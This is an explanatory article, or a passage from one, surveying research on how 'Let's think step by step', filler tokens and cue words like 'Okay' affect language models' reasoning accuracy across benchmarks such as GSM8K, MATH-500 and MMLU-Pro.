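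Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but newer models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer with just a number. Each prompt included 10 examples in the same format. One version of the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and another stated the problem five times.

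| Model | Direct answering | With filler | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |

For the last two models, none of the changes is statistically significant. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them are.

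A commenter suggested that the filler instructions might make the model try harder. Greenblatt then told Opus 4.5 it would get filler but provided none, and it scored 45.8%, almost the same as before. When he provided the numbers but described them as distractors, it scored 51.1%. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting, so the extra tokens themselves must have made the difference, at least for this model.

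Filler doesn't reliably help, though. On a set of generated arithmetic expressions, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. Stating the problem 10 times raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 68.3%.

Repeating a problem may also help because a model's attention covers only earlier text. The model first processes the start of the problem without access to the end, but in a second copy it can process the start again with access to the whole problem. Pfau and colleagues built a task in which the key to a coded list came only at the end. Repeating the list as filler raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%.

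*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports newer results for two open-weight models on tasks that require combining facts or manipulating text. When the models had to recall two numbers and add them, 50 filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. The researchers also copied the models' stored internal values at the filler positions from one question to another, which switched the answers. This is direct evidence that the models used those positions to work on the question.

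Filler helps much less than written reasoning. In Greenblatt's tests on the competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's direct-answering score by 5.8 points, while letting the model reason for up to 12,000 tokens raised it by 45.4 points, to 90.6%. Greenblatt used the model's built-in reasoning, so the larger gain doesn't measure the effect of adding a suffix to the prompt, but the comparison shows that most of the benefit comes from what the model writes.

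### Gains should grow with the number of dependent steps

If the sequential explanation is right, the suffix should help little on one-step problems and more as the chain of dependent results gets longer. The 2022 results fit this prediction for short chains, since the suffix helped on MultiArith but not on the easier SingleEq and AddSub. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning helps models carry out a plan more than it helps them form one, which also fits the explanation.

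The gain can't keep growing forever, because mistakes accumulate in written work as well. For a problem with k dependent steps, a rough formula is:

Gain(k) = pᵏ − d(k)

If a model has a 98% chance of getting each written step right, independently of the others, and needs every step to be right, it will solve about 92% of four-step problems but only 45% of 40-step problems. Writing out steps can therefore raise its score by at most 92 points on the four-step problems and 45 points on the 40-step ones, and by less if it already answers some of them correctly without steps. This may be why text-davinci-002 gained only half as much on GSM8K as on MultiArith, which has easier problems.

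In the statistical explanation, the gain from writing out steps also depends on how often the training data connects the facts in a question, so two questions with the same number of steps can gain different amounts.

As models improve, problems also have to be longer before writing out steps helps. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated how long humans would take to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time when it answers directly. For Opus 4.5 this was 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling about every nine months across models. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes. If this trend continues, short word problems like those in MultiArith will show little gain from written steps, even compared with direct answering.

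## How a phrase comes to trigger reasoning

Sequential computation explains why written steps help, and "Let's think step by step" makes a model write them. A base model only continues text, so the phrase must work by changing which kind of text is likely to come next. A question on its own could come from an answer key, where a bare number follows it, or from a tutor's notes, where the working comes before the answer. The phrase makes the tutor's notes much more likely.

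For a prompt x, the probability of a response splits into two parts, one for its opening c and one for the rest, y:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

A model can score badly because it answers poorly however its response begins, or because it rarely begins in a way that leads to a correct answer. Kojima and colleagues' template began the answer with "Let's think step by step", so the model did not generate its own opening. This technique is called prefilling.

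### Reasoning without a reasoning prompt

If good continuations already follow unlikely openings, a search should find them without a special phrase. Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, using a method they call chain-of-thought decoding. They gave base models a question in a plain "Q: A:" format with no instruction. Greedy decoding mostly produced direct answers. They then tried each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there.

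One question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered odd under greedy decoding. When it started from a less probable first token, it correctly wrote "Cage was born in 1964, an even year".

The method also has to pick one of the ten responses without knowing the correct answer. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence, which they defined as the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

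Δ = average of [P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)]

The greedy answer about Cage had a Δ of 0.117, while the answer that gave the year first had 0.978. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the responses with the highest Δ contained written reasoning. The scores below are for the full GSM8K test set.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
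| Default prompt, most common answer of 10 samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Default prompt, chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Suffix, greedy decoding | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Suffix, chain-of-thought decoding | 40.2% | 78.6% |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models nearly always started with a direct answer. Forcing different first tokens nearly doubled PaLM-2's score, with nothing in the prompt about reasoning. Adding the suffix raised PaLM-2's score even more and took only one response, while this search took ten attempts and a rule for choosing among them. According to *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), the search's top candidates are also often near-copies of the same wrong reasoning.

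### Two tokens that match reinforcement learning

Wang and Zhou searched again for every question. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for one short opening that would work on all of them. Their main model was Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have released its training data and intermediate checkpoints, and their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They chose the opening, or "cue", as follows:

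1. They found the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model was most likely to produce, averaged over 30 training problems.
2. They prefilled each opening and sampled 16 responses to each problem.
3. They planned to drop any opening that left many more responses without a readable answer, but none did.
4. They kept the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most often.

The procedure uses agreement as a stand-in for accuracy and never uses the correct answers. This worked well here. When the researchers later scored 500 openings on MATH-500, the best one beat the one they had chosen by only 1.1 points.

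The opening that worked best for Olmo was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". The full stop ends the prompt's last sentence, which a base model may otherwise continue before doing anything else. These two tokens raised the share of correct responses from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make responses with correct answers more likely, scored 75%. For a second base model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, equal to that of its version trained by reinforcement learning.

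The 42% score came from a prompt that began "Solve the following math problem step by step", so Olmo already had a reasoning instruction, which it often didn't follow. More than half of its responses began with a full stop and a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct. The most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem". On a question about a school where 834 students make up two-thirds of the total, prefilling "Answer" produced only "1002", while prefilling "Okay" produced 335 tokens of working and the correct answer, 1,251.

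Either half of the cue produces most of the improvement on its own. The full stop and blank line alone gave 76.6%, since the model nearly always wrote "Okay" next, and "Okay" alone gave 74.9%. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser that did have access to graded answers, selected the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%. This was the closest phrase in the study to the original suffix.

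Cued responses were longer, averaging 6,700 tokens compared with 4,800, so Wang and colleagues checked whether length explained the gain. Ten random openings also all made responses longer, but scored between 27% and 47%. When the researchers cut cued and uncued responses off at the same length and scored what remained, the cued ones scored higher from 1,000 tokens onwards. An opening that began with "To" scored 57%, with responses typically half as long as the uncued ones.

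Reinforcement learning seems to find the same openings. In the researchers' own training runs, it raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65. Given identical preceding text, the trained and untrained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and much less after that. The researchers then let one model write the opening and the other continue:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
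|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this test, almost all of the benefit of training was in the opening, but that may not hold generally. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) forced a base model to start with "Alright" on a different set of 120 problems. This recovered a substantial part of the gain from reinforcement learning, but a large gap remained. Using the trained model's tokens where the two models later disagreed raised the score from roughly 13% to 18%. Using the base model's own top choice in those places added only 1.5 points, so training had also improved some decisions in the middle of the solution.

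Some models have no such opening. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% with the same prompt as Olmo, mostly because 94% of its responses contained no readable answer. The best opening tested raised its score to 2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models may come from the reasoning text in their training data.

### Rewriting the training data

Olmo's developers finished its pre-training with a stage called mid-training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. That text includes about 149,000 reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions generated by other models, and 83% of them start with "Okay". To test whether this was a coincidence, Wang and colleagues retrained the checkpoint from just before mid-training on three versions of the text, keeping the document order and random seed the same. Each run used 10 billion tokens instead of the usual 100 billion.

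The first version was unedited. The second had every "okay" changed to "chicken". The third had the same change, and also had the label "Question:" replaced with "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives MATH-500 scores with each word prefilled after a full stop and a blank line.

| Training text | No prefill | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
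| "Okay" renamed "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Renamed, and "Okay" put before questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When the unedited model had to start its answer to a factorisation problem with "Chicken", it made up a different problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. This model still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird". A full training run on 100 billion tokens gave the same result with higher scores: 77% when answers started with "Chicken" and 75% when they started with "Okay".

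After the researchers removed "Okay" from the mid-training text, the model almost never produced it unprompted any more, but it reasoned as before when they supplied it. They think the model had probably learned the association from ordinary pre-training text, because "Okay" already improved scores before mid-training began. To break the association, they had to train the model to follow "Okay" with a question. After this training, the third model responded to the factorisation problem by writing an unrelated question about an equation.

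A word can also trigger reasoning when few examples begin with it. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the traces, yet in the unedited model it worked about as well as "Okay".

### "Think duck duck goose"

These cues all came at the start of the response, so Wang and colleagues separately tested instructions in the prompt. They replaced every "step by step" in the 10-billion-token mix with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and retrained Olmo. They then began the prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose", without prefilling any of the response.

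| Test | Unedited, "step by step" | Unedited, "duck duck goose" | Edited, "step by step" | Edited, "duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 12.2% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| GSM8K | 9.5% | 4.2% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.0% | 17.9% | 22.9% | 24.2% |

On MATH-500, the nonsense phrase went from 6 points behind the real one to slightly ahead, and the same reversal occurred on the other two tests. So a phrase doesn't have to describe a way of reasoning to work as well as one that does.

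These scores are very low, partly because the models had only a tenth of the normal mid-training. The released base model scores about 42% with the standard prompt and the same generation limit. But the phrase is also a weak instruction for a base model. The unedited model in this experiment scored 12% with "Think step by step" and 32% when the researchers prefilled "Okay".

A bigger problem is that every condition in the experiment included an instruction. The two phrases score about the same after the edit, which could mean that both help or that neither does. "Think duck duck goose" might even have lowered the unedited model's score by confusing it, in which case some of the later rise is only that confusion going away. The edit may also have had other effects, since renaming "okay" raised the score without any prefill from 13.8% to 23.3%. The researchers ran the training only once for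 each version of the text, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they repeated it.

The old phrase probably survived for the same reason as "Okay". The edit covered only mid-training, and the model had already seen "step by step" in its usual contexts during pre-training. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation for "Okay" but not for "step by step", and they didn't try giving "step by step" a competing use. The phrase's small rise, from 12% to 15%, has no obvious cause.

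The experiment is evidence that the phrase gets its effect from the text around it in the training data. It does not show that the model ignores what instructions mean. "Duck duck goose" replaced "step by step" everywhere in that data, so the model could learn it as a synonym, much as a reader works out an unfamiliar word from context.

### Does the suffix reveal an ability or add one?

Many researchers describe the suffix as bringing out something the model could already do. The argument is short:

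1. Adding the phrase doesn't change the model's weights.
2. The model solves more problems with the phrase than without it.
3. So the model was already able to solve those problems.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it can still teach the model a method. Wang and Zhou found that worked examples played more of a "teaching" role on artificial tasks, where the model copied the procedure they showed. Without such examples, chain-of-thought decoding raised PaLM-2's score on coin-flip problems from 70% to 94% with two flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, because the model wrote out the flips and then lost track of the coin's state. "Let's think step by step" contains no procedure to copy, so the argument that a prompt draws on an ability the model already has is stronger for this phrase than for few-shot prompts.

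One objection is that the phrase lets the model do more computation, a benefit of written reasoning that Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022. If a model can solve a problem only after writing 200 tokens, it seems odd to say that it could solve it all along.

What a gain shows about the model's ability depends on the baseline. A gain over direct answering shows how much writing out the reasoning helps, but not whether the model could have answered correctly without it. Under the default prompt, the model has the same generation limit with or without the suffix. If it answers in five tokens when it could have used thousands, it left available computation unused. It is then fair to call the model "already able", as long as that means able when allowed to write.

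More computation isn't enough by itself, as the random openings showed. Wang and colleagues also took the most common answer from several uncued Olmo responses, and needed nine responses and 6.7 times as many tokens to match a single cued response.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection, to the second premise. Pre-training rewards a base model for plausible text, correct or not. A good textbook may show a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that writes "C" may be about to add that C is incorrect. An evaluator who marks the "C" as an error has assumed that the model was attempting the question. If it wasn't, a low score without the phrase is weak evidence of what the model can do.

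Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the valid prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the invalid one has "Sam made dinner" as its second sentence. Most of the models usually completed the valid prompt with "Sam made dinner" and the invalid one with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. A model could produce both answers by copying the name that has appeared only once and the words that came after it. The researchers conclude that even the valid answers were a by-product of producing plausible text.

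That conclusion is hard to extend to arithmetic. No copying rule of this kind would get PaLM-2 to 63% on GSM8K. The prompts also contained no question, only an unfinished sentence leading up to some conclusion. But the point about failures is a good one, and Olmo illustrates it. When Olmo followed its single line break with "Problem", it was right 1% of the time. In one response that the researchers started with "Problem", it restated the task, listed the steps and stopped without calculating anything, so it didn't really attempt the sum.

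So the objection casts more doubt on the size of the suffix effect than on the idea that the ability was there. Some of the gain in a base model may come from attempting questions it otherwise wouldn't have attempted. Chan and colleagues accept that researchers can control for this problem by steering a base model towards following instructions, provided they check that the steering worked. Instruction-tuned models such as text-davinci-002 are less prone to the problem.

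The most direct test of the argument is whether the model also finds correct solutions without the cue when it gets more tries. When Olmo was given 16 tries at each MATH-500 problem, at least one response was correct on 94% of problems without the cue and 95% with it. A few of those correct responses will be lucky guesses, but most of the cue's 36-point gain on single responses must come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it already produced some of the time.

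Results are less clear-cut on harder problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, Qwen3-14B got at least one of 16 responses right on 38% of problems without its cue and 62% with it. Without the cue, correct solutions to some problems were too rare to appear in 16 tries. The model had the same weights in both conditions, so it could in principle solve these problems without the cue, but someone using the ordinary prompt would have had little chance of finding out.

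## Which technical questions gain and which do not

A technical question can ask for a calculation, a fact or both. Working out (17 × 24 − 58) ÷ 5 takes three steps that build on each other, while naming the element with the symbol W only requires recalling a fact. If written reasoning helps mainly by carrying results from one step to the next, it should help a lot with the arithmetic and very little with naming the element.

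Sprague and colleagues compared written reasoning with direct answering on a wide range of tasks, so their results measure the effect of written reasoning, not of the phrase itself.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system, as "12 × 4" does. One of its non-symbolic examples, from CommonsenseQA, asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. Someone could translate that into logic, but there is no standard way to do it. Many problems fall in between. In a murder mystery, the rule that the murderer needs a motive, the means and an opportunity can be stated formally, but the model still has to judge from the story who had a motive.

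### What 110 papers reported

The researchers started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset. Those 110 papers gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper reported results for several prompts, the researchers used the best chain-of-thought result and the best direct-answering result. They left out methods that call the model repeatedly or give it tools.

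Sprague and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without looking at the scores. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, the average was 56.1% without chain of thought and 56.8% with it. The researchers don't count this small gain as a success, because chain of thought uses far more computation than a direct answer.

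Some of the biggest gains outside the top three categories came from tasks with hidden calculation. A navigation task mostly requires the model to count steps, although it looks like spatial reasoning. Each item in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU contains two questions, so the model has to combine two answers before choosing an option.

The categories don't separate technical from non-technical work very well. Physics questions count as mathematics, and code generation is in the same category as translation. The averages also depend on which tasks researchers chose for testing chain of thought, and researchers may have favoured tasks where they expected it to help.

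### Twenty datasets and 14 models

Published results come from many different prompts and answer extractors, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets. They used 14 instruction-tuned models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with greedy decoding and no examples in the main tests. They adjusted the prompts and extractors until no model had more than 15% unreadable answers on any dataset, and most had far fewer.

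| Type of question | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

The mathematical gain is probably too low because one of the four datasets behind it is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% on it with either prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than Llama 2 7B, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Whatever the cause, scores at guessing level can't show whether reasoning helps. Without GPQA, the average mathematical gain is about 37 points. If its scores were usable, GPQA would be a good test of questions that need both knowledge and calculation.

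The three lower rows include 13 datasets, which make 182 pairs of a model and a dataset. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of them, after a strict correction for testing so many pairs. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 26 of the 59. Another 10 come from StrategyQA, where the questions combine several facts, so written steps can help recall when one fact leads to another. GPT-4o didn't gain on StrategyQA, though, scoring 85.5% when it answered directly and 84.5% with reasoning.

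### The equals sign

The average gain across all of MMLU's subjects is a poor guide to the gain on any particular question. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the questions and the models' responses to find out which questions gained. The classifier led them to a single useful clue, the equals sign, and checking for that alone identified these questions as well as the classifier did.

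They then split the questions by whether the question or the response contained an equals sign. They reported that questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, but this is close to the maximum across the 14 models. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. Even the median is large, since only about one MMLU question in ten has the sign. On MMLU-Pro, about four questions in ten have it, and they account for a median of 89% of the gain.

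The total gain is the sum of each group's share of the questions multiplied by its own gain:

Total gain = share with "=" × gain with "=" + share without "=" × gain without "="

Dividing each group's contribution by its share gives the gain within the group. For GPT-4o, the results are:

| Questions | Share of benchmark | Contribution to total gain | Gain within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with "=" | 10.3% | 2.4 points | About 23 points |
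| MMLU, without "=" | 89.7% | 1.8 points | About 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro, with "=" | 44.1% | 17.1 points | About 39 points |
| MMLU-Pro, without "=" | 55.9% | 0.6 points | About 1 point |

A question counts as having the sign if the model wrote an equation while reasoning about it, so nobody can fully apply the rule before the model has produced its reasoning. This limits its use as practical advice, although a person can often guess whether a question will lead to equations.

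### Questions that need both a fact and an equation

The subject of a question is a poor guide to whether it needs calculation. With chain of thought, Llama 3.1 70B gained 23.8 points on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and the same on the business questions, many of which involve sums of money. It gained 23.5 points on chemistry. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained 21.2 points on mathematics and 13.5 on physics. Sprague and colleagues published these figures only for the subjects that benefited most, so the figures don't show how much a typical subject gains.

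An optics problem in *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025), a set of university-level physics questions, shows how the two needs combine. Light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres comes from a slit 1 mm above a flat mirror. Some of it travels straight to a screen 1 metre away and some reflects off the mirror first, and the two parts form bright and dark bands. The task is to find how far apart the bands are.

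1. The fact: the reflected light behaves as if it came from a second slit 1 mm below the mirror, so the two sources are 2 mm apart.
2. The equation: spacing = wavelength × distance to the screen ÷ distance between the sources.
3. The calculation: 0.0005 mm × 1,000 mm ÷ 2 mm = 0.25 mm.

A model that misses the fact may use 1 mm as the distance between the sources and get 0.50 mm, which is also one of the eight options. Its arithmetic would be perfect and its answer wrong. Leaving lucky guesses aside:

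P(right answer) = P(right fact) × P(right calculation, given the fact)

Suppose a question requires a model to recall a fact and then reason from it, and that written steps raise the chance of correct reasoning from 40% to 90% without changing the chance of recall. A model that recalls the fact 80% of the time would go from 32% to 72% correct, a gain of 40 points. A model that recalls it only 20% of the time would go from 8% to 18%, a gain of 10 points. So on questions that need both recall and reasoning, models that recall more facts should gain more. Writing about the question's set-up may also help a model recall the fact, but only if the model has learned it.

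Missing knowledge is a common reason for wrong answers even when a model writes out its reasoning. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked experts to examine 120 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly after reasoning in writing. The experts attributed 39% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge of the subject and 12% to miscalculation.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

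To solve a word problem, a model has to turn the text into a series of operations and then perform them. Sprague and colleagues call these stages planning and execution, and tested them separately. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%, and the question is how many people attended if Kelly is right. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

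For this test, the models wrote their plans as Python programs for mathematics and as formal statements for logic. They then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to software: a Python interpreter for mathematics or an automatic theorem prover for logic. All the prompts included worked examples. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, while ContextHub and FOLIO test logical deduction. These are the scores for GPT-4o mini:

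| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, simple deductions | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then software | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

A plan alone added only 6.5 points on GSM8K, and carrying out the plan added another 53. The model needed the intermediate results as well as the plan, as the sequential explanation predicts.

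Software does better still when carrying out the steps is the hard part. On GSM8K-Hard, it beat ordinary chain of thought by 18 to 26 points for all four models, because an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. On the original GSM8K, the numbers are small and the models rarely miscalculate, so software helped only the weakest model, Mistral 7B, and slightly lowered the other three models' scores.

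Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as a poor but universal substitute for a solver. Their results support this for large numbers and for ContextHub, but less so for FOLIO, where a quarter of GPT-4o mini's formal statements didn't run and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses. When the statements did run, about 72% of the answers were right, which is close to the score with ordinary chain of thought.

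Larger numbers account for only part of GSM8K-Hard's difficulty. GPT-4o mini's score with the interpreter fell from 90.5% to 70.4%, although the size of the numbers makes no difference to the interpreter. Some of the altered problems may no longer make sense, or their answers may be harder to match.

Reasoning first can lead a model to skip a tool it would otherwise use. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model did the whole computation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. The same model had correctly called the code tool when it did not reason first.

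### Why MMLU-Pro gains more than MMLU

Wang and colleagues compared chain of thought with direct answering on both benchmarks:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 → 88.7 (+1.5) | 53.5 → 72.6 (+19.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 → 86.5 (−0.2) | 48.4 → 63.7 (+15.3) |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 → 79.4 (+1.4) | 47.5 → 55.7 (+8.2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 → 62.7 (−3.9) | 31.5 → 35.4 (+3.9) |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 → 62.4 (−3.6) | 27.0 → 33.7 (+6.7) |

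Their chain-of-thought prompt included five worked examples for each subject, so these gains don't measure the effect of the suffix. But the contrast doesn't depend on the examples. In zero-shot tests by Sprague and colleagues, GPT-4o gained 4.1 points on MMLU and 17.1 on MMLU-Pro. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that recent models hardly need worked examples, even ones written by stronger models.

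The main reason for the contrast is that MMLU-Pro requires more calculation. To build it, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added science problems from a teaching website and two collections of university-level problems. The website supplied 93% of the engineering questions, many of which require long derivations.

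By a rough estimate, GPT-4o's total gain on MMLU would rise from 4.2 to about 11 points if the share of questions with an equals sign were as large as in MMLU-Pro and the gain within each group stayed the same. Its gain on MMLU-Pro in that analysis was 17.7 points. The rest of the difference comes from a larger gain per calculation question. The problems added in MMLU-Pro take more steps, and GPT-4o had more room to improve on them.

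Having ten answer options instead of four makes a smaller difference. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't solve a question, solving an extra 10% of the questions adds 7.5 points with four options and 9 points with ten, because it would already have guessed a quarter or a tenth of those answers correctly. The gain with ten options is then only 1.2 times as large, which would raise GPT-4o's gain from 1.5 points to 1.8.

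In Wang and colleagues' table, chain of thought raised the MMLU scores of two models, hardly changed one and lowered two by almost 4 points, although the paper says that it hurts performance on MMLU. The two models that lost points appear to be base models, which may explain the losses. All 14 instruction-tuned models in the zero-shot tests by Sprague and colleagues gained on MMLU, though one gained only 0.2 points. Another possible cause is that Wang and colleagues picked a random option whenever they couldn't extract an answer, which would lower the score of a model that reasoned but didn't state its conclusion in the expected form.

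### A physics test against the default prompt

*QuantumBench* is useful because it compares a zero-shot reasoning prompt with the default prompt rather than with direct answering. The benchmark has 769 questions with eight options each, from courses on subjects such as quantum mechanics, optics and nuclear physics. Of these, 575 need algebra, 144 need numerical calculation and 50 test concepts without calculation.

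Minami and colleagues tested ten models that don't reason at length by default. Many improved, but the gains were generally small, even though 94% of the questions required calculation and the results so far suggest large gains on such questions. The most likely reason is that some models wrote out a derivation even under the default prompt, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

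The gains were largest for some of the stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max, and small for many older ones. Minami and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't make up for a lack of basic ability, as the formula for mixed questions predicts. Their other suggestion, that GPT-4.1 gained so much because it can process more than a million tokens, is less convincing because a solution to an undergraduate problem needs only a tiny fraction of that length. GPT-4.1's responses also became much more expensive.

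The gains appear only in a chart that doesn't separate the types of question, so it's unclear whether the 50 conceptual questions gained less than the others. Fifty questions would also be too few to detect a small difference.

### Where reasoning lowers the score

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where chain of thought makes models do worse. They started with six tasks from psychology where people do worse if they put their thoughts into words, and expected the same of models on three of them.

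In one of the three tasks, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, and seven of the eight models tested with and without a reasoning prompt lost accuracy. The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o without a reasoning prompt to a different model, o1-preview, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

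In another task, models had to find a face they had just seen among five candidates. All six models scored lower with chain of thought, although the drop wasn't significant for one. The third task asked models to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it with certainty. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it tended to get stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, probably because it kept relying on the feature that was right 80% of the time.

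None of these is the kind of technical question found in benchmarks such as GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. But the letter strings complicate the idea that reasoning helps with symbolic problems, because their hidden rules form a formal system. The difference may be that in arithmetic the model already knows the rules and only has to apply them, while with the letter strings it has to infer them from examples. A technical task that depends on spotting a pattern in data could have the same problem, but the study didn't test one.

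In one of the other three tasks, the closest to physics, models saw a picture of two cups of different shapes and had to choose how much water to put in one so that both would start to spill at the same angle. Chain of thought made no significant difference for any of the five models. They scored between 31% and 42% on 100 four-option questions, so the test could have missed a modest effect. On a task of spotting contradictions between sentences, which is closer to formal logic, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by more than 40 points on two of the three sets.

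*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the form of a response. Its main benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, all but one of the models satisfied fewer requirements. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 0.4 points.

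The researchers marked only the final answer, so a comma in the reasoning didn't count against the model. They read the responses and found that reasoning often led models to focus on the content and miss simple requirements, or to add a helpful explanation that broke a rule. In other cases reasoning helped, such as in producing valid JSON, a structured data format.

IFEval doesn't test technical knowledge, but many technical questions have similar requirements, such as giving only a number or rounding to two decimal places. A model could solve such a problem with the suffix and still lose the mark because it added a sentence of explanation.

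Two newer studies look at models that can think at length before answering. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions that includes some about everyday physics, longer thinking sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on non-technical questions about what other people believe.

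Mathematics scores can also fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy rose as reasoning got longer, then fell as errors accumulated. With the suffix itself, the largest loss on technical questions so far is GPT-4.1's on AQuA-RAT. Its algebra problems are the kind that should gain, though misread answers may explain part of the loss.

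## Score changes caused by answer extraction and length limits

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can change a model's score even if the model solves the same number of problems. The phrase makes outputs longer, moves the answer to the end and changes its format. An extraction rule designed for short answers may then miss the answer, and a generation limit set for them may cut the output off before the answer appears.

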